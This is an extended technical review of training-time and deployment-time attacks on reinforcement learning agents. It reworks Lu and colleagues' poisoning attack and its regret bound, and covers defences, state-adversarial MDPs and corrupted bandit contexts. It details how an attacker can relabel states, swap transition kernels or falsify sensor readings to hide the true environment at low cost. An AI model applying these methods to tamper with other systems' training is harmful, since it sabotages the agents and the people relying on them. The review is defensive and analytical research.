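| a, b | 0 | 8.66 | 4.33 |
| b, a | 8.66 | 0 | 4.33 |
| a, a | 7.21 | 8.10 | 7.66 |
| b, b | 8.10 | 7.21 | 7.66 |

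For instance, the policy "a, a" makes the agent switch states at every step under X₁. Its value from state 1 is then 2.29, a loss of 9.5 − 2.29 = 7.21. Under X₂, the same policy keeps the agent in its starting state, which is optimal from state 1 but loses 8.10 from state 0.

The smallest loss from a wrong policy is 7.21, so Δ = 7.21. Since Y gives no information about X, Pe is ½, and the theorem gives a regret of at least about 3.61. The best deterministic policy loses 4.33. This is above the bound because no single policy achieves the smallest loss in every case. A policy that loses 7.21 under one kernel loses 8.10 under the other, so the agent does better to plan for one kernel and lose 8.66 half the time.

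Le Cam's two-point method gives the exact figure, 4.33. Whichever deterministic policy the agent picks, its losses under X₁ and X₂ add up to at least 8.66, so the larger loss is at least half that.

Lu and colleagues use the example for a different purpose, to show that an agent unsure of its kernel may have no policy that is best from every starting state. Averaged over the two kernels, "a, b" has a value of 4.65 from state 0, while "a, a" has a value of 1.41. From state 1, "a, a" is better, with a value of 5.89 against 5.17 for "a, b". An agent that knew it would start in state 1 could therefore reduce its average loss to about 3.61. The 4.33 figure applies because R takes the worst starting state separately for each kernel.

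### How much does Fano's inequality give away?

The simpler form of Fano's inequality used earlier replaces H₂(Pe) with its largest value, 1 bit. With two equally likely kernels, this form gives a regret bound of zero, even if the attacker hides X completely.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, single out this case and recommend the sharper original, which keeps H₂(Pe) and has log₂(M − 1) in place of log₂ M. A wrong guess leaves only M − 1 candidates for the truth, hence the M − 1. When the attacker hides X completely, the three forms give these lower bounds on Pe:

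| Equally likely kernels | Simplified form | Form in Lu and colleagues' theorem | Sharp form | True Pe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the two-state example, the theorem's form of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on regret of only 1.64, less than half the 3.61 that follows from calculating Pe directly.

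Even the sharp form of Fano's inequality can be loose when the observations carry some information. Suppose there are two equally likely kernels, and the attacker shows the agent the true one half the time and otherwise shows a third kernel that reveals nothing. The agent receives half a bit on average. It must guess blindly half the time, so Pe is 0.25, but the sharp form gives a lower bound of only 0.11. That bound would be exact if the same half bit arrived as a report that is wrong 11% of the time. The inequality uses only the amount of information, so its bound must hold even when the information arrives in the form most useful for guessing.

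### The planning experiment

Lu and colleagues also calculate the regret in a task with three states arranged in a circle. The actions are "left", "right" and "stay", and the discount factor is again 0.9. Remaining in state 2 gives the largest reward, 0.95. Under X₁, the actions do what their names suggest. Under X₂, "left" moves the agent right, "right" keeps it in place, and "stay" moves it left. The kernels are equally likely, and the attacker picks Y by a coin toss.

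Lu and colleagues searched all 27 deterministic policies and found a compromise that is optimal for neither kernel. This policy chooses left in states 0 and 1 and stay in state 2. They report a regret of 3.84, or 44.3% of the optimal value.

These values come from an iterative calculation that stopped early. Lu and colleagues put the value of remaining in state 2 at 8.658, which counts only the first 23 steps. The full value is 9.5. With exact values, the compromise loses 4.29. The optimal policy for X₁ does slightly better, losing 4.20, or 44.2% of the optimal value. The reported percentage is therefore about right, but the best response is not a compromise.

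The theorem guarantees a regret of only 0.385, about an eleventh of the exact figure. The guarantee depends on Δ, the loss from the least harmful mistake. Here that mistake is going from state 0 to state 2 by way of state 1, which is wrong in either kernel but loses only 0.77. In the two-state task, where every mistake caused a large loss, the bound was more than 80% of the true regret. Larger environments are likely to contain some mistake that hardly matters, which makes Δ small.

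### Why regret stops rising before the attack is complete

Lu and colleagues then assign the attacker a cost of 1.5 for showing X₂ when the truth is X₁, 2 for the reverse, and zero for showing the true kernel. The regret from the most damaging attack rises with the attacker's budget until the budget reaches 0.711, then stays constant. Hiding X completely has a cost of at least 0.75, which is more than the attacker needs to cause the maximum regret.

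The exact values show why. The cheapest way to cause damage is to disguise X₁ as X₂ with some probability p and always to show X₂ truthfully, at an average cost of 0.75p. A report of X₁ is then always true, and the agent loses nothing by believing it. After a report of X₂, the agent has two serious options. The optimal policy for X₂ loses 8.95 if the truth is X₁, which adds 4.475p to the regret. The optimal policy for X₁ loses 8.40 if the truth is X₂, which adds 4.20. The agent takes the cheaper option, so

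R = the smaller of 4.475p and 4.20.

Regret stops rising when p is about 0.94, at a budget of about 0.704. The reported 0.711 reflects the shortened calculation. From there on, the same policy is best after every report, so hiding the remaining information about the true kernel, about 0.03 bits, cannot increase the agent's regret.

An attacker who minimises mutual information needs a budget of 0.7285 to reach the same peak. It uses part of this budget to hide information the agent does not need.

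Showing X₂ every time hides X completely with the least corruption. It requires 0.75, against 0.875 for the coin toss, and no randomness. An agent can reverse a deterministic attack only if each true kernel produces a different report, so it cannot distinguish two true kernels that produce the same one. The attacker needs randomness only when every available deterministic attack is reversible by itself, as with a relabelling of the states.

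### Tests on learning agents

Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on agents that learn by trial and error. One test used a grid of 12 states, with a reward of 1 for reaching one square, a penalty of 1 for reaching another and a small penalty for each step. The agent moved in its intended direction with probability 0.8 under one kernel and 0.2 under the other, and otherwise slipped sideways. A coin toss decided which kernel it trained on. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and then followed the policy it had learned. It lost more under this attack than under a deterministic attack that it could reverse.

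The other test used cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The attacker added -0.3, 0 or 0.3 to each of the four readings of position and speed, and kept the choice fixed throughout training. The agent used a neural network to estimate the values of its actions. Lu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the attack significantly lowers an agent's expected reward.

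Neither test measures the regret in the theorem, though. The agents followed policies learned from the false environment, whereas the theorem concerns the best response of an agent that knows its training may be worthless. On the grid, such an agent might choose a cautious route that works tolerably at both slip rates. The measured losses show that the attack harms ordinary learners, but they may overstate what a well-informed one must lose. The difference isn't always large. If an agent in the two-state example simply believes the report, it is right half the time and loses 4.33 on average, the same as the best deterministic policy.

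In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues applied the relabelling attack to an environment with three states and three actions. The true kernel was one of six relabelled versions of the same table, all equally likely. The attacker chose one of the six relabellings at random, and the agent estimated the kernel by counting transitions over 100 steps. The estimated kernel contains no information about the true one, so a guess based on it alone is wrong five times in six. They found that regret increased over 20 training episodes.

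However, the attacker left the rewards alone, and in this experiment each of the nine state-action pairs has a different reward. For example, going right from state 1 always earns 2.3, and no other pair does. An agent that knows the reward table can therefore work out its true state from a single reward and undo the relabelling.

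## Which assumptions does that bound need?

Lu and colleagues call their attack "invincible" and say it works "no matter what defense the recipient agent uses". Their theorem, R ≥ Δ · Pe, supports this for an agent that uses its training observations to choose one action for each state, then always takes that action. Other agents might randomise, remember recent events, or learn from rewards as well as state reports. Some of these abilities remove most of the loss, while others barely reduce it.

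### A separate optimal policy for each kernel

The theorem requires that no two kernels share an optimal policy. If four equally likely kernels share an optimal policy and the attacker hides which kernel is true, the agent guesses the wrong kernel with probability 3/4 but incurs no regret. Grouping the kernels that share an optimal policy and defining Pe as the probability of guessing the wrong group fixes this.

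Lu and colleagues' own relabelling experiment needs this repair. It has six possible kernels and three actions, and "right" always earns slightly more than "stay" or "left". With the discount factor of 0.9 from their other examples, "right in every state" is optimal for both the kernel they print and the version with states 0 and 1 swapped, and "left in every state" is optimal for two others. The six kernels have only four optimal policies. If kernels with the same optimal policy are grouped together, an agent with no information picks the wrong group with probability 2/3, compared with 5/6 for the wrong kernel. In one of the kernels, choosing "stay" instead of "left" in state 2 loses only 0.09 out of about 30, so even after the repair, the theorem can't guarantee a regret above 0.06 here.

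The theorem also needs a positive Δ, meaning that every wrong policy loses at least some fixed amount. If the optimal deterministic policy is unique, this holds for deterministic policies, because a finite MDP has finitely many of them. It fails for randomised policies. In the two-state example, an agent that follows the optimal policy for X₁ but takes the wrong action in state 0 one time in a hundred loses about 0.008 under X₁. With one mistake in a thousand, it loses about 0.0008. The loss can be made arbitrarily small this way, so no positive Δ covers every policy other than the optimal one.

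A weaker condition is enough. Write Lᵢ(π) for the loss of policy π under kernel Xᵢ, from the worst starting state. The condition is that no policy does well under two kernels at once:

Lᵢ(π) + Lⱼ(π) ≥ 2s for every policy π and every pair of kernels.

Chen, Foster and colleagues use a condition of this form to recover Le Cam's method, and *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) builds its lower bounds on a similar separation between pairs of distributions. Under this condition, a policy can lose less than s under at most one kernel. If the observer in the theorem's proof guesses that kernel, the agent loses at least s whenever the guess is wrong, so

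R ≥ s · Pe.

With only two kernels, the bound doubles to R ≥ 2s · Pe. After any report, the average loss is at least the smaller of the two kernels' probabilities times the sum of the two losses. These smaller probabilities add up to Pe over all reports.

This version covers randomised policies, which do slightly better than deterministic ones in the two-state example. The best memoryless policy takes action a in state 0 about two thirds of the time and always takes action b in state 1. Its average loss is 4.17 (0.39 under X₁ and 7.95 under X₂), compared with 4.33 for the best deterministic policy.

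The condition also shows when an attack can't do much harm. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which works only if it has learned to interpret such maps, or it can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. If finding the otters is worth 1, peeking loses 0.05 whatever the map means. If the robot knows it should peek, an attacker who corrupts its map-reading training can't make it lose more than that.

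### A policy without memory

Lu and colleagues contrast their setting with Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which an agent updates its beliefs about the kernel and plans with them. They don't track beliefs, because their agent's beliefs stay "ambiguous" throughout training. But the attack ends when training does, so the agent sees true states at deployment, and in the two-state example it learns from its first move which kernel it is in.

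Suppose the agent starts by following the plan for X₁ and switches to the plan for X₂ if the first move goes the wrong way. Under X₁ it loses nothing. Under X₂, its loss depends on the starting state:

- From state 1, action b takes it to state 0 and earns 0.30. It then follows the right plan, which is worth 8.7 from there. The total is 0.30 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 8.13, a loss of 9.5 − 8.13 = 1.37.
- From state 0, action a leaves it where it is and earns 0.06. The total is 0.06 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 7.89, a loss of 8.7 − 7.89 = 0.81.

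From the worst starting state, the agent loses 1.37 under X₂ and nothing under X₁, so its average loss is 0.685. No agent can achieve a lower average, because either first action from state 1 is wrong under one of the kernels and loses at least 1.37 under that kernel.

| What the agent can do at deployment | Smallest possible sum of losses under X₁ and X₂ | Average loss when training reveals nothing |
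|---|---|---|
| Follow one fixed action per state | 8.66 | 4.33 |
| Toss a fresh coin for each action | 8.34 | 4.17 |
| Remember its first move | 1.37 | 0.685 |

Pe is ½ in every row, so the attack hides the kernel equally well in all three cases. Only the loss from a wrong guess changes. The same calculation for the three-state circle shows the loss falling from 4.20 to about 0.74.

Memory helps more in longer tasks. If the discount factor in the two-state example rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the best fixed deterministic policy loses 44.4 on average, because it may spend far longer in the wrong state. An agent that remembers its first move loses 0.72.

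Such an agent doesn't have to retrain, because its policy can be complete before deployment as long as it may depend on the history of the episode. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent left uncertain by its training generally has this form, and that the best memoryless policy is generally randomised. They illustrate this with a game in which an agent guesses the label of an image until it is right, losing 1 for each wrong guess. If two labels are equally likely, a deterministic memoryless agent has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, in which case it repeats the mistake until the episode ends. An agent that tosses a coin each time averages one wrong guess, and one that remembers its first guess averages half. In their test on pictures of clothing, a standard deep Q-learning agent repeated its wrong guesses and did worse than agents that guessed randomly or by elimination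 after a mistake.

In most environments, the agent needs more than one move to identify the kernel. On Lu and colleagues' grid, the agent goes in its intended direction with probability 0.8 under one kernel and 0.2 under the other. A majority vote over five moves in open squares identifies the kernel correctly about 94% of the time. If a penalty square is nearby, the agent may incur the penalty while making these moves.

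Work on robots that train in simulators gives more general bounds. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study an agent that trains on M possible kernels with equal weight, without learning which is the real one. Lu and colleagues' agent is in the same position after an attack that hides everything. The loss is again the value gap against the optimal policy for the real kernel, but over a single run of H steps. If the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded average time, the best policy with memory loses at most order √H, ignoring logarithms. If each pair of kernels also differs clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows only like log³ H. Without memory, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) measures the same gap and also lets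 policies depend on history, so memory is a normal assumption in this field.

Even an agent with memory can't avoid all of the loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that for any policy, some set of M kernels forces a loss of order √(DMH), where D bounds the average travel time between states. The kernels in their proof are so similar that the agent can't quickly tell which is real.

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows all M candidate kernels and faces the real one for T episodes. It can compare two candidates at a time by going to the state and action where they differ most, observing the outcomes, and dropping the less likely candidate. When one candidate is left, it follows that candidate's optimal policy. If the candidates are clearly separated and the agent can reach the states that distinguish them, its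 cumulative regret is of order M² log(MT), leaving out the episode length, the degree of separation and smaller logarithms. A fixed wrong policy has regret proportional to T. They also construct cases where regret must grow at least like M log T, so testing many candidates can still cause large regret.

A practical defence of this kind predates the attack. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) connect several learning systems to a server that learns what their environments have in common. Before deployment, an agent takes the server's model, adjusts it to a few transitions from the real environment, and repairs its policy using imagined trajectories. In a three-dimensional grid world, poisoned policies performed well again after two episodes. Lu and colleagues cite this paper only for its account of how to attack a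 training environment.

Xu and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the server and that the environments differ only in settings such as surface friction. They tested against an attacker who steers the agent towards a chosen policy but doesn't use randomness to hide the kernel. However, the agent relearns the kernel after training, so the defence doesn't depend on reversing the attack. The randomness that prevents Lu and colleagues' attack from being reversed therefore doesn't protect it against this defence.

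### Different labels in training and deployment

In its simplest form, Lu and colleagues' attack relabels the states at random during training. This does damage only because the labels change back afterwards.

Suppose a one-to-one relabelling σ applies in training and deployment alike, so the agent always sees σ(s) when the true state is s. If P is the true kernel, the agent observes the kernel

P′(σ(s′) | σ(s), a) = P(s′ | s, a),

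with the rewards attached to the new labels in the same way. This is an ordinary MDP with the same number of states and actions. For any policy π that uses true labels, there is a policy π′ that takes the same actions under the new ones, π′(σ(s)) = π(s). The two policies produce the same true states, actions and rewards with the same probabilities, so they have the same value. An optimal policy for the observed MDP therefore earns as much as an optimal policy that sees the true states. Any algorithm with a regret guarantee for S states and A actions keeps it.

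Zero mutual information between the true kernel and the observed one forces regret only when the agent needs information about the true kernel to choose its actions. The mutual information is the same whether or not the labels change back, and in the six-kernel experiment it is zero in both cases. If the labels persist, the agent still can't tell which of the six true kernels it is in, but it doesn't need to, because the kernel it has learned will determine the results of its actions.

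Lu and colleagues' cart-pole attack is also a one-to-one relabelling, since it adds a constant to each sensor reading. A sensor that is off by 0.3 throughout training and deployment needn't lower the agent's best achievable reward. The attack does harm when somebody fixes the sensor between training and deployment and the agent keeps using its old policy.

The argument fails if the relabelling merges two states, for example if every item on the conveyor belt is reported as red. It also fails if the labels change while the agent is using them, since the agent then no longer faces one fixed MDP.

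### No other source of information

The theorem uses Y to mean the false kernel, but its proof needs Y to include everything the agent learns before it commits to a policy. If the agent also sees some further signal Z, the relevant quantity is

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y).

The second term can be large even when the first is zero.

In the relabelling experiment, Z is the reward. Lu and colleagues write the corrupted training data as a series of false states, true actions and true rewards, and each reward gives away the true state:

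| Action | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Stay | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Right | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The agent can ignore the state reports, read each true state from the digit before the decimal point of the reward, and count transitions between those states, so it doesn't have to undo the relabelling. Identifying one kernel among six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The false kernel provides none of this information, while 100 steps of rewards from a well-chosen mix of actions should provide nearly all of it.

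The agent must know the reward table, because only the kernel is uncertain in Lu and colleagues' model. The reward function is a fixed part of the MDP, and the agent needs it to calculate a policy's value under each possible kernel. An agent that knew neither the kernel nor the rewards would face a different problem, with a different Δ. The agent in the experiment uses only the reported transitions, so its rising regret measures the effect of discarding its best evidence.

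The attacker can close this gap by falsifying the rewards to match the false states. For example, if it reports state 0 when the agent goes right from state 1, it must also report a reward of 1.3 instead of 2.3. The agent then sees a consistent MDP with the false kernel, as the theorem requires. But the attacker must now also control the reward signal and know the reward table. Lu and colleagues present relabelling as an easy attack because it requires only access to the state reports.

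The agent learns less from rewards when they are rare. In a maze where the reward is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, the agent can learn the exit's label from true rewards but little about the other labels, so relabelling could still hide most of the maze's layout. If the rewards don't depend on the state, the agent learns nothing about the labels from them, but the attack is harmless because the kernel doesn't affect the agent's total reward.

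Changing the training environment itself avoids the problem. In the two-state example, relabelling would not work because swapping the names of the states leaves both kernels unchanged, so the attacker has to change what the actions do. The agent's moves during training then actually follow Y, and it earns the rewards for those moves, so the rewards contain no information beyond Y.

### A known prior and a single draw

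The lower bound also covers agents that don't know the probabilities of the true and false kernels, and such agents may do much worse. In the two-state example, an agent that has no prior and must choose one deterministic policy can't guarantee a loss below 8.10, nearly twice the 4.33 that a well-informed agent loses on average.

The bound depends on the prior being uncertain. An attack on training can withhold new information, but it can't erase what the agent already knew. Pe is therefore at most the probability that the agent's best guess before training is wrong. If X₁ has probability 0.9 in the two-state example, an agent that ignores its training and follows the plan for X₁ loses 0.87 on average, and the theorem's lower bound falls to 0.72. In the air-defence story, a country with good intelligence about its opponent's defences has less to fear from a deceptive response to its drones.

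The assumption that the attacker draws only once matters when the attack hides the kernel only partly. Suppose the two kernels are equally likely and the attacker shows the wrong one with probability 0.4. If the attacker draws once and keeps the result throughout training, the agent's best guess is wrong 40% of the time. If the attacker draws again for every training episode, the true kernel usually appears more often than the false one, and a majority vote over 101 episodes is wrong only about 2% of the time. The theorem still holds in the second case, but Y then stands for all 101 kernels shown.

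An attack that hides the kernel completely doesn't have this weakness. If the attacker shows each kernel half the time, regardless of which is true, the agent learns no more from a thousand independent draws than from one. An attacker with a limited budget therefore has more reason to keep its first draw.

### When training is the only chance to learn

An agent that learned nothing from training can't avoid the loss of 0.685 in the two-state example, even if it has memory, so in that sense the attack does beat every defence. More generally, R ≥ s · Pe holds for any agent if s covers every policy the agent could use and Pe accounts for everything it could have seen. Lu and colleagues haven't shown that the loss stays large for an agent that is free to learn at deployment.

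Lu and colleagues' case for ruling this out is clearest in the air-defence example. Country B launches one large attack, and if it has misjudged country A's defences, it finds out when the attack fails. They describe their setting as offline, meaning that the attacker first changes the kernel and the agent then chooses a policy based on what it saw. This setting is a reasonable description of decisions that an agent can't take back.

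Chen, Hu and colleagues give a precise example, though they use it to show why their own guarantees require an agent to be able to recover from mistakes. The agent begins in a room with M doors and can never return after leaving it. Behind one door it earns 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and behind the others it earns nothing. Each of the M possible kernels puts the reward behind a different door, and nothing in the first room shows which kernel is real.

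With ten doors and an episode of 100 steps, the right choice earns 98, because the first two steps earn nothing. An agent whose training revealed nothing picks the wrong door with probability 0.9 and loses 88.2 on average. Lu and colleagues' theorem gives the same figure, since Δ = 98 and Pe = 0.9. Randomising doesn't help, and neither does memory, because the agent learns whether it chose correctly only after the choice is final.

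Even the air-defence example may be less final than this. If B could send its attack drones in waves and recall the later ones, the first wave would reveal whether A's defences were real, and B would risk only that wave, not the whole force.

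## What if each state report can be falsified while the agent acts?

An agent trained on corrupted data can often recover once it observes true states, but not if the adversary keeps falsifying state reports at every step. Regret can then grow linearly in T, even if the agent has a perfect model of the environment.

### The state-adversarial MDP

In the state-adversarial MDP of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary picks each report ŝ from an allowed set B(s) that depends on the true state s. If the agent has a memoryless policy π, its value against the worst adversary satisfies

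V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

This is the usual Bellman equation for the value of a policy, except that the adversary picks the report that is worst for the agent. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for V converges to the solution, because each application multiplies the error by at most γ.

With a single item on the conveyor belt, the adversary can report either colour as the other. The policy "red left, blue right" then has a worst-case value of 0, because the adversary can swap the colours. "Always left" and tossing a coin both have a worst-case value of ½.

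Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one, because the agent can't choose the best action for each state separately, as it could in an ordinary MDP. Its response to the report ŝ applies in every true state that the adversary may report as ŝ, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another.

### Two confusable states are enough

Suppose that in each round the state is X or Y with equal probability, regardless of what happened before. One action earns 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the other does the reverse. If the adversary sends the same report every round, the agent can't tell the states apart, as in the earlier example of the belt on which every item looked red. Every algorithm then has an expected regret of T/2 against the clean benchmark and zero against the same-view benchmark.

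Regret grows linearly in this way only if B(X) and B(Y) share a report, no action does well in both states, and both states keep occurring whatever the agent does. If X occurs with probability p, the loss is T times the smaller of p and 1 − p, because the agent can always act as if it were in the more common state.

When an adversary can falsify state reports, some different states can almost always produce the same report. If the adversary may report X as Y and may also report Y truthfully, then "Y" can come from either state. If a sensor can be wrong by up to ε, any two states up to 2ε apart can produce the same reading. In practice, this overlap matters only when the states need different actions. For example, a GPS error of a metre is harmless on an open road but not beside a wall.

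The adversary can also cause losses when no single report fits every state. Let three equally likely states form a ring, each with its own correct action, and let the adversary report either the true state or the next one in the ring. Each report then fits two states. If the adversary chooses between its two options with equal probability, the agent is wrong half the time and again loses T/2. The agent can't be forced to lose more, because it can choose with equal probability between the correct actions for the two states that fit the report. If the adversary could give all three states the same report, the loss would be 2T/3.

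### When memory helps

As Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, point out, an agent that faces a fixed adversary strategy is in a partially observable MDP. It can keep a belief b, a probability for each true state, and update it after taking action a and seeing report o:

b′(s′) is proportional to P(o|s′) · Σₛ P(s′|s, a) · b(s).

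If each state is drawn afresh, the sum doesn't depend on the agent's earlier beliefs, so memory doesn't help. If states persist, the sum depends on earlier evidence. Suppose the colour on the belt stays the same from one item to the next with probability 0.9, and the adversary still reports every item as red. An arm that sees its rewards can repeat its last push if that push was rewarded and switch otherwise. It is wrong about 10% of the time, while an arm without memory is wrong half the time.

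Memory can help even when the agent doesn't see its rewards. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe an environment where one state always leads to state 1, and the adversary must report that state truthfully. An agent that remembers just having been in that state knows it is now in state 1, whatever the next report is.

The adversary can use memory too. Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game on the ring described above. The agent first chooses A, which leads to state 2 or 3, or B, which leads to state 1 or 2. It then sees a report and takes a final action that determines its reward. To hide the state completely, the adversary must report state 2 as "3" after A and as "2" after B. An adversary without memory has to treat state 2 the same way after either action, so it can't hide the state completely in both cases.

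They also solved a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway:

| Value to the agent | No adversary | Neither side has memory | Both sides have memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.857 | 0.759 | 0.817 |

Giving both sides memory hurts the agent in the first game and helps it in the second. With Freeway's standard start, a fixed sequence of moves was optimal, so false reports had no effect. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to randomise the start between two similar screens before the adversary could harm the agent.

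### No policy need be best from every starting state

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state. Zhang and colleagues found a state-adversarial MDP with three states where no memoryless policy has this property, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that memory doesn't help there. With a discount factor of 0.99, two simple policies have these worst-case values:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 or 3 |
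|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 |

A policy that was best from every starting state would need a value of at least 50 from state 1 and 100 from state 3. To earn anything from state 1 when the reports are true, it must at some point take action 2 after receiving only reports of "state 1". But the adversary can send the same reports when the agent is really in state 3, where action 1 earns 1 per step and keeps the agent in place. The agent then takes action 2 there too, earns nothing for that step and leaves the state, so its value from state 3 is below 100.

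"The best policy against the worst adversary" is therefore a usable benchmark only once one specifies where episodes start. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a best policy with memory exists for any given distribution of starting states. Together with some adversary strategy, this policy forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

### Computing the benchmark

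To find such an equilibrium, they convert the problem into a one-sided game, in which the adversary sees the true state and the agent doesn't. An algorithm by Horák and colleagues (2023) already solves games of this kind, but it requires both sides to move at the same time, whereas here the agent acts after seeing the report. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore split each step in two:

1. In true state s, the adversary picks a report from B(s) while the agent has only a dummy move. The agent sees the report, and the game moves to a copy of s.
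2. In the copy, the agent picks a real action while the adversary has only a dummy move. The agent earns its reward, and the next true state follows with its original probabilities.

Each step becomes two half-steps, so the discount factor for a half-step is √γ. Rewards arrive in the second half-step and are multiplied by 1/√γ. The reward in step t therefore has weight (√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹/√γ = γᵗ, as before. Every strategy in the original game corresponds to one in the new game with the same value, so an equilibrium of one gives an equilibrium of the other.

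The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the game's value and narrows them until they differ by at most a chosen ε. Solving a random game with ten steps and 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds on one processor core, and every two extra steps multiplied the time by roughly 20 to 30. The algorithm requires the transition probabilities and the sets B(s). It gives the value a learner should be compared with, but not how much the learner must lose before reaching it.

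### What must a learner lose?

Few cumulative-regret lower bounds exist for learning in this model. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, prove one in which the attacker chooses a strategy for each of T episodes. The benchmark is the single policy, possibly with memory, that would have earned the most against those same strategies, so it sees only false reports too. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of the form

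(a polynomial in S, A and H) × Tᵅ, with α below 1.

Learners in ordinary MDPs can achieve bounds of this form. The result holds even if the adversary has only one false report available in each state.

A variant of the conveyor belt shows how this can happen. A shift of ten items now gives a single reward of 1, and only if every push is right. The true state now includes whether the arm has already made a mistake. Before the first shift, the adversary tosses a coin for each of the ten positions, and in every shift it swaps the colours at the positions where the coin landed heads. Once the arm has made a mistake, the adversary reports colours truthfully but conceals the mistake.

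The reported colours look random, so only the final reward tells the arm whether it got the whole pattern right. Each shift tests one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. The chance that the arm has found the right one by shift t is at most t/1,024, so over 512 shifts it earns at most about 128 on average. A policy with the right pattern built in would earn 512 from the same reports, so the regret is at least about 384, or ¾T. With H items per shift, the regret is also at least about ¾T when T = 2ᴴ⁻¹, and for large H it exceeds any bound of the form above. More computing power doesn't help, because the arm lacks the information.

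Regret stops growing once the arm has found the pattern, so the theorem doesn't imply that linear regret lasts forever. Liu and colleagues show that a learner can treat K policies as the arms of a bandit and keep its average regret against the best of them below 2H√(K log K/T) over T episodes. A finite set of policies is always enough to match the full benchmark, but it may have to be very large. In one MDP with two states and two actions, any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies falls short of the benchmark by at least ¼ against some attacker. For H = 10, bringing this bound down to a tenth of the maximum reward takes about 2.8 million episodes with K = 1,024 and about 3,200 with K = 5.

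Five policies were enough in Liu and colleagues' experiments with four simulated robots. On one walking robot, their method earned an average of 5,803 under the strongest attack, compared with 2,722 for the best earlier method. The hard case behind their lower bound also requires the adversary to make the agent confuse states that behave very differently. The bound may not apply if the adversary can make only small changes and similar states have similar rewards and transitions, a question they leave open.

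The learner needed up to 800 episodes to find the best of its five policies. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't adapt this way, because it would change its policy only after a crash. That is a fair criticism of low regret as a goal when a single episode can be catastrophic.

### False contexts in a bandit problem

A contextual bandit is the one-step case. In each round the learner sees a new state, called the context, before it pulls an arm. In the linear version, the context gives d numbers for each arm, and the arm's average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. In *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021), an attacker alters these numbers before the learner sees them but doesn't alter the rewards. The attacker's budget C is the total distance by which it moves the contexts of all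 arms over all rounds, including arms that the learner doesn't pull.

Their learner estimates θ by regression, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward, and pulls the arm with the highest total. False contexts can distort the estimate by an amount that grows with C, so a learner that knows C can enlarge the bonus to compensate. Its regret is then at most of order d(C + 1)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the learner doesn't know C, it restarts at regular intervals and uses a second bandit algorithm to choose a guess for C from 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For large T, the regret bound then grows like √d(C + 1)T^(3/4).

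These bounds are useful only for small budgets, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret over T rounds can't exceed T. Ding and colleagues' experiments used T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100. For these values, the first bound is about 1.01 million even without its constants and logarithms, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 1 million. Their algorithm did beat three standard ones under attack, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

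No matching lower bound is known. *Online learning with Corrupted context* (2020) proves a lower bound of order √(dT) for contexts corrupted at random, but this is the same as the bound without corruption.

The argument with two confusable states gives a bound that grows with C. Suppose θ = (0.71, 0.71), and in each round a coin flip decides which of two arms has the context (0.71, 0.71), worth 1, and which has (0.71, −0.71), worth 0. The attacker reports both as (0.71, 0), so even a learner that knows θ loses ½ per round on average. Each false report of the pair uses about 1.41 of the attacker's budget C, so the attacker can corrupt about C/1.41 rounds and force a regret of about 0.35C, as long as C/1.41 is at most T.

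Even without corruption, regret of order d√T is unavoidable when the number of arms is unlimited. Together, the lower bounds therefore grow like d√T + C, while the upper bound grows like dC√T. For false rewards, *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimal order as d√T + dC. It remains open whether false contexts are inherently that much more harmful or the known algorithms are suboptimal. Ding and colleagues expect the answer to depend on C and T jointly. They cite an earlier result that an algorithm with regret f(T) on clean data has linear regret once C is of order f(T).

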